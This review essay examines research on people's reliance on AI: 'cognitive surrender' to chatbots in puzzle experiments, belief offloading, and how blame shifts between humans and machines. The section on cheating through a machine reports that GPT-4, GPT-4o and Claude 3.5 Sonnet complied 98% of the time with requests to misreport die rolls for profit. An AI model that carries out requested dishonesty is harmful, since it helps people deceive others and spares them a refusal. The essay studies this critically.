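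Existing skills may fade too. Endoscopists found adenomas, a type of bowel growth, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before they got an AI detection tool. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it. The study was observational, so something else that changed between the two periods may explain the drop. Cash and colleagues are less worried about basic abilities, since years of research on "brain training" suggest that practice does little to alter them.

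If offloading weakens skills, it could reinforce itself. In Risko and Gilbert's model, people use an aid more when they doubt their own ability. A doctor who knows they have become worse at spotting adenomas has more reason to rely on the tool, even if the tool has not improved. That doctor is also less able to notice the tool's mistakes.

Much depends on which parts of a task people keep for themselves. Cash and colleagues imagine a student with a mathematics problem, who might ask an AI for a hint or an explanation, review its solution, or submit its answer unread. In the last case the student has stopped supervising the work, which is close to what Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender. Cash and colleagues also leave open whether people will come to mistake an AI's output for their own thinking. That could hardly have happened in the tracking task, because the screen marked the participant's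 circles in yellow and the program's in violet.

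## Solving puzzles with a chatbot that is wrong half the time

The tracking program never made a mistake, but the chatbot in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) answered about half of people's puzzles wrongly. People could decide when to consult it. In the first study, those who consulted it when it was wrong gave its answer as their own four times in five, which Shaw and Nave count as cognitive surrender. The experiments are good evidence that the chatbot changed people's answers, but weaker evidence that people stopped thinking, because Shaw and Nave infer this from the answers.

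### A test with tempting wrong answers

The Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005, consists of short problems in which a wrong answer comes to mind almost at once. In an example from *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (2026), the tall members of an athletics team win three times as many medals as the short members. If the team has 60 medals, how many did the short members win? The right answer is 15, because the tall members then won 45, and 15 + 45 = 60. The tempting answer is 20, a third of 60, but then the tall members would have won 60 and the team 80. The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to suspect that the first answer might be wrong.

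For their first study, Shaw and Nave gave seven puzzles of this kind to 359 people in a university laboratory. They randomly assigned 121 to work alone and 238 to work with a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o model and was built into the survey page. For each puzzle, a hidden prompt made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random. Either way, the chatbot sounded confident and added a short explanation. People in the chatbot group could ask it anything, as often as they liked or not at all, before typing their own answer.

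### What Shaw and Nave mean by surrender

Many psychologists divide thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. Shaw and Nave add a System 3, reasoning done outside the brain by AI. Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the business school where both work, reports their view that System 3 now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do.

In this theory, a person who *offloads* thinks about the problem, gets help from the AI, and then thinks about its response, while a person who *surrenders* glances at the problem, asks the AI, and passes on its answer without deliberating. Both may type the same thing, so they differ only in their thinking.

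Shaw and Nave also define surrender more broadly, as a tendency to defer "judgment, effort, and responsibility" to the AI, and elsewhere describe it as marked by "passive trust". Under this definition, a person could surrender because they trust the chatbot, want to save effort, or would rather not be held responsible. The term therefore covers several causes that a researcher might want to tell apart.

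### Results of the first study

Participants opened the chatbot on 54.4% of the puzzles where it was set to be right and 52.8% of those where it was set to be wrong. When they opened it, they followed its advice 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Worked alone | 45.8% |
| Had the chatbot, and it was set to be right | 71.0% |
| Had the chatbot, and it was set to be wrong | 31.5% |

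The last two figures include people who never opened the chatbot. Shaw and Nave call the gap between the two figures the behavioural signature of cognitive surrender. But a gap would appear unless people ignored the chatbot or could always tell its good answers from its bad ones. Even someone who checked every answer carefully but sometimes missed a mistake would do better with good advice than with bad.

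People with the chatbot were also more confident, averaging 77.0 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 65.3 for people working alone. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not reliably less confident. Some of the increase was justified, since the chatbot group averaged about 51% correct, five points better than people working alone. But if we treat the scale as an estimate of the percentage of answers that were right, people working alone overestimated themselves by about 20 points and people with the chatbot by about 26. Nobody in the study learned whether their answers were right, so they could discover the chatbot's errors only by solving the puzzles themselves.

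### Thirty seconds per puzzle

For the second study, Shaw and Nave recruited 485 people, some in the laboratory and some online. Everyone had the chatbot for all but one puzzle, which they solved alone. About half had to answer each puzzle within 30 seconds, and a missed deadline counted as a wrong answer.

People with a time limit opened the chatbot on 49.9% of puzzles, slightly less often than people without one (53.9%), although Shaw and Nave had expected them to rely on it more. When the chatbot was wrong, people with a time limit followed it about as often as those without (72.3% and 74.6%).

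The deadline made people worse at the puzzles, and it affected frequent and infrequent users of the chatbot differently. Shaw and Nave called the 315 people who opened it at least twice "AI-Users" and the other 170 "Independents". The last column below is the simple average of the two before it.

| | Puzzle solved alone | Independents | AI-Users, chatbot right | AI-Users, chatbot wrong | AI-Users, average |
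|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 46.9% | 51.5% | 80.0% | 20.4% | 50.2% |
| 30 seconds | 32.6% | 34.0% | 71.3% | 12.1% | 41.7% |

Without a time limit, the AI-Users did about as well overall as the Independents. With a 30-second limit, the AI-Users did almost eight points better, even though the chatbot was wrong half the time. Participants chose how much to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but their scores on a short test of fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) were nearly the same. Consulting an unreliable chatbot seems to have been a reasonable choice for people with no time to work out the answer.

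### Sorting the answers into surrender and offloading

Shaw and Nave then pooled 9,593 answers from 1,372 people across these two studies, a small online sample, and a third study that added payment and feedback. People's odds of answering correctly were about 16 times higher when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong. The more often people had used it, the more their accuracy depended on its accuracy.

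To separate surrender from offloading, they looked at cases where people had opened the chatbot and it was wrong. They counted a case as surrender if the person gave the chatbot's answer (73.2%) and as offloading if the person rejected that answer and got the puzzle right (19.7%). In the remaining 7.1%, the person rejected the chatbot's answer and gave a different wrong one.

These categories do not match the theory well. People who reject the chatbot's answer and solve the puzzle themselves have done the mental work, yet they count as offloading. The tracking students did leave work to a program, but they would not fit any category because their program was never wrong. The count also leaves out everyone who copied a *correct* answer without thinking, although that is also surrender by Shaw and Nave's definition.

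The effect of time pressure shows that the categories can mislead. In the pooled analysis, the deadline roughly tripled the odds of surrender relative to offloading, though the estimate was very uncertain (odds ratio 3.19, 95% interval 1.03 to 9.88). Offloading fell by about 12 percentage points, to 6.2%, and failed attempts to do better than the chatbot rose by about 8, to 13.8%, so the share of people who took the chatbot's answer can have risen by only about 4 points. Most of the change came from people who rejected the wrong answer but could not find the right one in time.

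*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) makes a similar inference. It reports that students spent less time on mathematics problems and learned less once they had generative AI, and describes this pattern as the behavioural signature of surrender across a whole population. But students would also learn less if they simply practised less, without surrendering their reasoning.

### How much trust alone would explain

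Suppose someone has worked out an answer and the chatbot gives a different one. Let *s* be the chance that the person's own answer is right, and *q* the chance, in the person's opinion, that the chatbot's is. If the two make their mistakes independently, the chatbot is the more likely of the two to be right when

*q*(1 − *s*) > *s*(1 − *q*)

which simplifies to *q* > *s*. People who worked alone got 46% right. For a person with that record, following makes sense if they think that the chatbot solves more than 46% of such puzzles. If they think it solves 90%, its answer is more than ten times as likely to be right as their own. They could reach that conclusion after thinking hard about the puzzle, and Shaw and Nave would still count them as having surrendered.

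Participants could not see the prompts that made the chatbot wrong, so they had to rely on their general impression of AI. Even if they had known that the chatbot was right only half the time, following it would have been reasonable, since a person working alone was right 46% of the time. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be adaptive or even optimal, but they claim that people stop deliberating whether or not doing so helps them.

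The chatbot's wrong answers were also the mistakes that people tend to make by themselves. Someone who has already thought of 20 medals and reads "20" from the chatbot has their mistake confirmed. We can estimate roughly how often this could have happened in the first study. Judging from the other figures, people who left the chatbot closed must have got about 45% right, which is as good as the group working alone. Those who opened it would therefore probably have got about 46% right without it. Out of 100 puzzles on which they opened it and it was wrong, they copied its answer on 80, so they can have solved at most 20. Unaided, they would have solved about 46, so the chatbot led them to miss about 26 that they would otherwise have got right. On the other 54 puzzles where they copied its wrong answer, they would probably have been wrong anyway.

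This reduces the effect by about two-thirds but does not remove it. Participants also had little reason to rely on trust for these puzzles, because the answers are easy to check. Anyone who multiplies 20 by 3 sees that the total cannot be 60, however good the chatbot is supposed to be. Participants who would have done that calculation when working alone evidently skipped it, or did not believe the result, once the chatbot had given an answer.

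### Who followed the wrong answers

In the first study, the odds of following a wrong answer were about 3.5 times higher for each standard deviation of extra trust in AI. People who trusted AI more also opened the chatbot more often. In the second study, trust again strongly predicted following the chatbot. These results fit Shaw and Nave's account, which lists high trust among the causes of surrender. But Shaw and Nave measured trust after the puzzles, so following the chatbot may have raised people's trust.

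The evidence on fluid intelligence was less consistent. In the first study, people who scored one standard deviation higher on the two-minute test had about a quarter of the odds of following a wrong answer. In the second, scores did not predict who followed wrong answers. In the pooled data, people with higher scores lost less accuracy to bad advice. People who like effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call *need for cognition*, also lost slightly less.

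Any link between intelligence and resistance to the chatbot's wrong advice would be hard to interpret. Someone good at puzzles is more likely to have worked out the correct answer, 15, before reading the chatbot's "20". That person has more reason to doubt the advice, but isn't necessarily more inclined to question it.

### When the chatbot is almost always wrong

Other researchers have tried to design experiments in which trusting the AI would not be sensible. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people in five experiments about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details unlikely to appear in online text, so that their language model would get the answers wrong almost every time. Participants could always decline to answer.

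In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 3%. In another, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 when people had the AI. Among participants with no money at stake, those without AI gave the right answer 27.5% of the time and those with it 9.2%. Some of the people with the AI must have abandoned an answer they knew or could have remembered.

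Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the lower rate of "I don't know" cannot reflect sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable. But participants didn't know that. From their point of view, an AI with broad knowledge had answered a question they were unsure about, and when no money was at stake, a wrong answer was no worse for them than "I don't know". Marcoccia and colleagues recognise that the cause is still unclear. People may have trusted the AI, having an answer available may have made it feel easier to commit to one, or the answer's fluency may have removed the signal that normally makes people pause. They recommend that researchers directly measure whether people verify the advice.

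### What checking would reveal

If four people all type "20" after reading the chatbot's answer to the medal puzzle, Shaw and Nave would count each of them as having surrendered.

| What the person did | What could give it away |
|---|---|
| Thought of 20 first and took the chatbot's answer as confirmation | A first answer of 20, written before opening the chat |
| Worked out 15, then decided that the chatbot must know better | A first answer of 15, followed by a switch |
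| Tested the chatbot's explanation and missed the flaw | Time spent reading it, or further questions in the chat |
| Pasted in the puzzle and copied the reply | A few seconds on the page, and no idea afterwards why the answer should be 20 |

Only the last person fits the definition of surrender. The person who worked out 15 trusted the chatbot, and the person who tested its explanation made an honest mistake. Asking everyone for a first answer would separate these cases, but it would also make people think, which might prevent the surrender researchers want to observe. Designers of decision aids already use this method, called cognitive forcing, to make people less reliant on AI. Researchers can avoid the problem by recording what people do while they work. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), for example, records whether people follow the links a language model provides and whether they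 search the internet themselves.

The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) warns that few studies measure scepticism directly, and that the accuracy of people's final decisions is only an indirect measure of it.

The most useful experiment on checking an AI's answers is in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026). It showed 208 people eight claims each, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. An AI labelled each claim true or false, stated how certain it was, and was wrong on half of them. Participants could click two boxes to read the documents the AI had used. They then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

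Most participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. They used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong, so they were far more selective than Shaw and Nave's participants. The figures are not directly comparable, because participants could easily avoid deciding by choosing "do more research", an option the puzzles did not offer. Warren and colleagues also designed their task to focus people's attention on judging the AI.

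People who trusted the AI more used its verdicts more (a correlation of 0.43) and said less often that they had based their decisions on the evidence (−0.29). *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports a similar correlation between trust and accepting answers (0.57) for an AI that was right 70% of the time. The negative correlation could mean that people who trust the AI see less need to check the evidence, or that people who check find mistakes and lose trust. Participants' comments support both explanations. One wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed", and another said that the AI seemed less trustworthy when its decision contradicted the evidence.

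Warren and colleagues also randomly gave some participants a written explanation of either the AI's verdict or its certainty, and gave the others only the verdict and the certainty score. Without an explanation, 83% of participants opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. Reported trust did not differ detectably between the groups. People may have considered the explanation a good enough substitute for the documents, which would mean they offloaded part of the checking. This did them little harm here, as the groups given explanations did not accept wrong verdicts more often.

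Shaw and Nave's chatbot also explained its wrong answers. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which includes the fact-checking study, Sun (2026) warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its decision. A person who is convinced by a chatbot's argument that the answer is 20 medals has done some thinking, but less than the puzzle requires.

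Convenience also matters a great deal. Warren and colleagues put the documents on the same page, and nearly everybody looked at them. Few people look at sources when they have to follow references to reach them. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that users of several chatbots hovered over or clicked on fewer than 25% of the references. ChatGPT's users clicked on about 12%, and participants often agreed with answers whose references they had not viewed. This behavior is consistent with people mainly trying to save effort.

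### Beliefs that outlast the conversation

Shaw and Nave write that people who surrender may come to believe that the AI's reasoning is their own. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, set conditions for something close to this. They define *belief offloading* as using an outside resource, deliberately or not, to form, maintain or revise a belief. An exchange with an AI qualifies if it meets three conditions:

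- *Dependence*: the person adopts the belief at least partly because of what the AI produced.
- *Commitment or action*: the person then reasons from the belief or acts on it.
- *Sustained conformity*: the person's later reasoning and actions stay in line with the AI's original output.

In their example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, and it suggests Waitrose, an upmarket supermarket. The newcomer keeps shopping there, and eventually both the newcomer and other people see the newcomer as part of a "posh" crowd. Without the suggestion, the newcomer might have gone to the cheaper Aldi.

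Shaw and Nave's results meet these conditions only in part. Their random assignment is a good test of dependence, and it suggests that a large share of the people who gave the chatbot's wrong answer would have been wrong without it. Typing an answer is an action, but a weak one, since people can type 20 without believing it. The raised confidence suggests that many did believe it. Shaw and Nave have no evidence about sustained conformity, because they did not ask participants the same questions again a week later. Guingrich and colleagues write that this condition excludes one-off reliance, but they are not quite consistent, since they also write that earlier stages may already qualify as belief offloading.

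The conditions for belief offloading are stricter than those for surrender about how long a belief must last, but they don't limit how much the person thinks. Someone who argues with a chatbot for an hour, is persuaded by good reasons and holds the new opinion for years meets all three conditions. Guingrich and colleagues even allow that the person may feel entirely autonomous. Belief offloading could therefore occur without surrender, as in this case, and surrender could occur without belief offloading, as when someone copies an answer and forgets it by the evening.

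### Watching professionals delegate

Puzzles take a minute or two, and the results have no lasting consequences. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists at a large technology company during a longer task. Each had 30 minutes and an AI coding agent to build a model that predicted which employees would leave a company. Participants thought aloud, and the researchers recorded their screens and their messages to the agent.

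The data did not record who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute. Without intervention, the agent built the substitute from the same variables that it then used for prediction. The resulting model appeared to be over 90% accurate but gave no information about who would leave. Eleven of the 20 submitted notebooks contained this error.

Before the session, the researchers asked participants how much they trusted AI with such work and how comfortable they were delegating it. Those with higher scores were later more confident in the result (a rank correlation of 0.68), more engaged and more satisfied, but their notebooks were not detectably more complete or more valid. Unlike Shaw and Nave's trust ratings, these were collected before the work, so relying on the agent during the task cannot have produced them. But the score combines two separate things, trust and comfort with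 delegating, and people with more expertise also tended to score higher. The study had 20 participants, and Ma and colleagues present their results as hypotheses for larger studies.

The recordings come closer to evidence of surrender than the puzzle experiments do, because they show what people did before accepting the work. Two designers submitted notebooks with every required part but could not explain how their models worked, and had not realised that the crucial data were missing. On average, the people who understood their work best had completed only about 30% of the notebook, compared with 76% for the others. Expertise did not always help, as when one experienced data scientist handed the whole job to the agent's automated helpers, ignored their intermediate steps, and ran out of time before reviewing the result.

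What people had said about delegating was only weakly related to how involved they stayed. The designer with the lowest score for trust and comfort finished 63% of the notebook with the agent's help. The designer lacked the skills for the task and felt uncomfortable asking the AI to do it, but saw no alternative. Afterwards, they gave the work the lowest possible rating for both success and confidence.

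## Letting a machine carry the blame

The people who copied a chatbot's wrong answers to puzzles harmed nobody else and would not have to explain themselves. When a decision affects others, a person may want a machine's help in order to shift some of the blame onto it, whether or not it saves effort or improves accuracy. In 2017, the German airline Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system for a sharp rise in fares that had angered the public. Andreas Mundt, the president of Germany's competition authority, replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms".

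Responsibility offloading can lower how responsible a person feels (*felt responsibility*) or how responsible others hold them (*assigned responsibility*). A person may also choose the machine to avoid being blamed by others or feeling guilty, which is called *strategic delegation*.

Whether people accept responsibility, how carefully they act and how much others blame them are separate questions, and evidence about one is poor evidence about the others. *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes surveys in which people generally said they accepted responsibility when operating a self-driving car, yet those who trusted the system more were less likely to stay alert enough to take over. Leniency from others can explain why someone turned to a machine only if that person expected it.

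### Rewarding people who delegated

In *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), Feier, Gogoll and Uhl tested Mundt's claim in a German university laboratory in 2019, before chatbots were in general use. Each of the 149 participants answered ten logic puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or those of a substitute would decide another participant's bonus. For half of them, the substitute was another person in the room. For the rest, it was an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room did, and participants saw a chart of its errors.

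Participants then judged the person who had made this choice for them by adding or taking away up to 40 points, worth €4. Before learning what had happened, they chose an amount for each of four cases, depending on whether the person had delegated and whether the answer was right. The table shows the average number of points awarded.

| | Used own answers | Delegated |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, could delegate to a person | 20.28 | 20.94 |
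| Right answer, could delegate to a machine | 23.78 | 27.00 |
| Wrong answer, could delegate to a person | 7.29 | 8.26 |
| Wrong answer, could delegate to a machine | 8.53 | 12.96 |

After a wrong answer, people who had delegated to a machine received about 4.4 points (44 cents) more than people who had relied on themselves (*p* = 0.041). Delegating to a person made no significant difference. Feier and colleagues concluded that people can shift blame to machines but not to other people.

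The numbers support the first half of that conclusion better than the contrast. A significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other do not show that the groups differ. The figure was 12.96 points for delegating to a machine and 8.26 for delegating to a person, a difference of 4.7. Based on the published standard deviations, the margin of error on that difference is roughly 7 points either way, so it could easily be due to chance.

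Participants also did not seem to choose the machine to protect themselves. About 56% delegated to the machine and 46% to the person, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.28). Those who delegated were mainly people who thought they had made more mistakes in the puzzles or who disliked risk. They resembled the participants who set reminders because they doubted their memories, and such doubt is a reason to offload a task.

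### Punishing people who followed bad advice

In Feier's experiment, bad outcomes were honest mistakes. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, studied people who had acted selfishly after a machine encouraged them to. They first had 60 people choose between keeping 100 points, worth £4, and keeping 60 points and giving 40 to a carbon-offset charity. Before choosing, some read advice from another person, some from the language model GPT-4, and some read none. The advice recommended either the selfish or generous option.

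Another 633 people, a representative American sample, then judged these choices. They knew what each decision-maker had chosen, who had advised them and which option the adviser had recommended, but did not read the advice. Each judge had 70 points and could spend up to 20 in each case to punish the decision-maker, who lost three points for each one spent. Punishing cost the judge money, so it is better evidence of disapproval than a rating.

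| What the selfish person had been advised to do | Points spent on punishment |
|---|---|
| No advice | 5.41 |
| Be selfish (human adviser) | 4.35 |
| Be selfish (AI adviser) | 4.33 |
| Be generous (human adviser) | 6.21 |
| Be generous (AI adviser) | 6.03 |

Selfish advice reduced the punishment by about a fifth, and it made no difference whether the advice came from a person or from GPT-4. Leib and colleagues had planned a sample large enough to detect a one-point difference. A machine was thus as good an excuse as a human adviser, but only for people who followed its advice. People who ignored its generous advice were punished more heavily than people with no adviser.

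Judges also divided responsibility between the decision-maker and the adviser. When a selfish person had followed selfish advice, judges assigned them about 62% of the responsibility if the adviser was human and 64% if it was an AI. So judges held people who followed an AI slightly more responsible, but did not punish them more. Leib and colleagues suggest that the gap may have been too small to affect a costly decision. The format may also matter, because judges had to consider both parties when dividing responsibility but could punish only one.

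### Drivers and their assistants

A machine can reduce the blame on its user only if people are willing to hold it responsible for something. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) tested whether people do this even with a simple device that only warns its user. In the study, 746 people read about a driver whose car had an AI assistant that gave warnings by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The story varied in whether the assistant was active and whether the drive ended in a crash or a narrow escape. In a follow-up study, 194 people read the crash story with a warning system that was not described as AI.

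Readers rated the responsibility of the driver and the system on a scale from −100 to 100. The table shows how much each rating changed when the system was active instead of inactive.

| | Driver | Warning system |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistant, crash | −28 | +47 |
| AI assistant, crash avoided | −43 | +137 |
| Ordinary warning system, crash | −17 | −14 |

Readers held the AI assistant partly responsible, although they agreed in every version that it was a tool. It made no difference whether the assistant spoke or vibrated the wheel, so the effect did not depend on a humanlike voice. Readers did not shift any responsibility to the ordinary warning system.

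Longin and colleagues conclude that responsibility is shared with an AI but not with a mechanical tool. Their evidence is strong that the word "AI" made people willing to blame the system, but weaker that it excused the driver any more than an ordinary warning light would have. The driver's rating fell by 28 points with the AI and by 17 with the ordinary system. The researchers treat the 17-point drop as no effect, but only half as many people took part in the follow-up as in the crash part of the main study, and the margins of error overlap.

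Relying on the assistant was also a poor way for a driver to escape blame. Readers rated the driver 68 points more responsible than the assistant when the crash happened, but rated the two about equally responsible when it was avoided.

### Responsibility without much trust

If people blamed machines only when they trusted them to do a job properly, blame and trust should rise and fall together. Liu and Li (2026) measured both in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*. They randomly assigned 300 adults to one of three versions of a fictional legal case in which a human reviewer worked with an AI system and the resulting recommendation gave too little weight to mitigating information.

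In the version with low AI involvement, the AI searched for and organised documents, and the reviewer assessed the evidence alone. With moderate involvement, the AI drafted a recommendation that the reviewer could inspect and reject. With high involvement, the AI did most of the analysis, and the reviewer mainly looked for obvious procedural errors before confirming the result. Readers then answered questions on seven-point scales.

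| | Low | Moderate | High | Effect size (η²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility of the human reviewer | 5.56 | 4.44 | 3.87 | 0.386 |
| Responsibility of the AI | 1.99 | 3.22 | 4.76 | 0.721 |
| Trust in the AI | 3.15 | 3.52 | 3.73 | 0.074 |

The last column, eta squared, is the share of the variation in people's answers that the version they read accounts for. It would be 1 if everyone who read the same version gave the same answer and the versions led to different answers, and 0 if the averages for the three versions were identical. The version accounted for 72% of the variation in how responsible readers thought the AI was, but only 7% of the variation in how much they trusted it.

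As the AI's role grew from low to high, its responsibility rating rose by 2.77 points, while trust in it rose by 0.58. Even in the high version, average trust stayed just below the middle of the scale. Readers could therefore shift responsibility from the reviewer to a system they did not especially trust.

They also did not treat responsibility as a fixed total to be split between the human and the AI. The two ratings added up to 7.55 in the low version and 8.63 in the high one. Between the moderate and high versions, the AI's rating rose by 1.54 points but the human's fell by only 0.57, so the AI's added responsibility did not relieve the human to the same degree.

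Stories like these, which psychologists call vignettes, tend to produce large effects, so the effect sizes need careful reading. Liu and Li wrote the differences into the text, so a reader who learned that a reviewer only checked for procedural errors had more or less been told how much responsibility to assign. Readers knew nothing else about the reviewer, whereas in a real inquiry people would disagree about motives, workload and past conduct. That disagreement would add variation unrelated to the AI, and eta squared would shrink even if the AI mattered just as much.

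Liu and Li also changed what the AI did, how much authority the reviewer had, and how easily the reviewer could intervene, all at the same time. Readers may have excused the reviewer because the reviewer had little power, and might have done the same if a junior clerk had done the analysis instead of the AI. Readers also rated their trust only after learning that the recommendation was wrong, which probably kept those ratings low. The low level of trust is therefore weaker evidence than the difference in how far the two ratings moved.

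### Cheating through a machine

The judges, drivers' critics and legal readers were all assessing someone else's responsibility. People's own sense of responsibility is harder to measure, because they may not admit to feeling less guilty. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) instead studied what people do when a machine can cheat for them.

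In the first study, 597 people watched ten die rolls on a screen and received one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they had seen. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others had to leave the reporting to a simple program, and the researchers varied how they gave it instructions:

| How the participant instructed the program | Share who were honest |
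|---|---|
| No program, reported the rolls in person | about 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number, such as "if 2, report 6" | about 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of example reports for it to learn from | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues argue that people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest, and that vague instructions let them profit without giving up that self-image. A person who writes "if 2, report 6" has ordered a specific lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit leaves the method to the machine.

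The 15% figure exaggerates the difference, though. The dial had seven settings, and the researchers counted only "maximize accuracy" as honest, so people who set it at random would have been honest about 14% of the time. With three sets of examples, people choosing at random would have been honest a third of the time. Carelessness cannot explain everything, because the vaguer instructions also led more people to choose full cheating over partial cheating, and the main results held when the researchers analysed the size of the false reports. But people may also have taken the dial's "maximize profit" label as permission to cheat, since the researchers had provided it.

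The guilt explanation remains an inference. Köbis and colleagues asked participants about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern. They also expected more people to choose optional delegation if the instructions could be vague. In the second study, with 801 people, about half delegated whichever method was available. Like Feier's participants, the people in this study used the cover a machine gave them but did not seem to look for it.

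Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language, once for a human agent and once for a language model. Participants described about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating. There was no clear evidence that they asked for more cheating from the machine than from the human (*p* = 0.12). In a similar experiment about declaring income for a tax that went to the Red Cross, participants meant the machine to declare 82.9% of their income and the human 85.0%, a small but statistically reliable difference. So the form of the instructions mattered far more than whether a machine or a person received them.

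Machines complied with requests to cheat more often than people did. When participants asked for full cheating in the die-roll task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced, complied 98% of the time. Across the two tasks, human agents complied with only about 25% to 40% of such requests, even though they earned more by complying. Someone who asks another person to lie for them risks a refusal and perhaps an awkward conversation, which may make them more aware of who is responsible.

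### When the human keeps the blame

Much of the evidence so far suggests that a machine takes some responsibility off its user, but other research finds that people blame the human *more* when a machine is involved. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four studies with about 1,800 people. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank, either two humans or a human and an AI system, that had made a harmful mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants. The story did not reveal which member was at fault.

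Participants divided responsibility between a human and their partner on a scale of 0 to 100, where 100 meant the human was fully responsible. In the first study, they imagined being that human and gave themselves 47.8 points when their partner was an AI and 40.8 when it was a colleague. In the other studies, the difference was between 9 and 14 points. The difference appeared whether people were judging themselves or somebody else, and whether the mistake was serious or as minor as misfiled documents.

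Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to *perceived autonomy*. People think an AI works within limits set by others, so they see the human as the one who could have questioned or overruled it. In the second study, ratings of autonomy statistically accounted for a little under half of the difference. Perceptions of the AI's mind did not explain the difference, so who people think was in charge seems to matter more here than how they credit a machine with thoughts and aims.

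These results conflict less with the earlier ones than they seem to, because the comparisons differ. Liu and Li compared an AI that did a lot with an AI that did little. Longin and colleagues compared an active assistant with an inactive one. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI with a human partner. A machine can relieve its user of some responsibility, but less than a colleague would. Leib's responsibility ratings fit this pattern, since judges held people who had followed an AI slightly more responsible than those who had followed a person.

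Studies disagree on whether people excuse themselves more readily than they excuse others. Dong and Bocian (2023), in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, report three preregistered studies with 1,259 people in which participants held AI responsible for their own wrongdoing but not for other people's. In Nyilasy's fourth study, an AI partner raised the human's share of the blame about equally whether participants judged themselves or someone else. Those participants were imagining a job at a bank and had little to gain by excusing themselves.

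Observers can also focus on the human even when a machine plainly does the better work. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people played a student planning a semester with an academic adviser. In some versions the adviser missed an invalid course choice. Either the adviser later caught the mistake in a rule book, or an AI found it, either because the adviser had asked it to check or because it monitored the conversation automatically. The student always ended up with a correct schedule.

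Participants who saw the adviser make a mistake trusted the adviser less and were less willing to return. They did not trust the AI any more for having caught it. Kim and colleagues conclude that people still held the adviser responsible, but they measured trust, not responsibility, and acknowledge that this is an inference. The inference is risky, given how far apart Liu and Li's two ratings moved. Longin's readers gave an assistant a great deal of credit for preventing a crash, and Kim's participants might have credited the AI with saving the schedule without trusting it more. The AI in Kim's experiment also never made a mistake, so no one could have blamed it for one.

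American law does not treat an AI system as a party that can be at fault. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 199 mock jurors divide fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that offered the AI, and the AI itself, in cases such as a fake kidnapping carried out with a cloned voice. About 36% of the jurors gave some fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI cannot legally bear fault, and the jurors divided it again among the other three. Depending on how the researchers calculated it, some of the AI's share moved to the user or the victim in 27% to 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, so a user who expected the machine to take the blame could still be held partly at fault.

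Philosophers such as Matthias and Sparrow have worried about *responsibility gaps*, in which an AI causes harm and no human had enough control over it to deserve blame. According to *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, people in the United States, Japan and Germany were willing to hold humans responsible for harm caused by AI systems under their supervision. The public seems inclined to blame a person whether or not such gaps exist.

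### Following a system one does not trust

A person can use a system as a shield without trusting it to help them reach their goal. They need only expect colleagues, managers and jurors to be more lenient if they follow it than if they don't, so they could do so even if they know the system is mediocre.

Radiologists face this incentive. Medicine@Brown (2025) reports a study in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality, such as bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The study's lead author, Michael Bernstein, warns that missing something an AI had correctly found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it with no AI involved. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes other research by the team, in which jurors were less likely to find a radiologist liable for a missed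 bleed if the radiologist had agreed with the AI than if the radiologist had disagreed with it.

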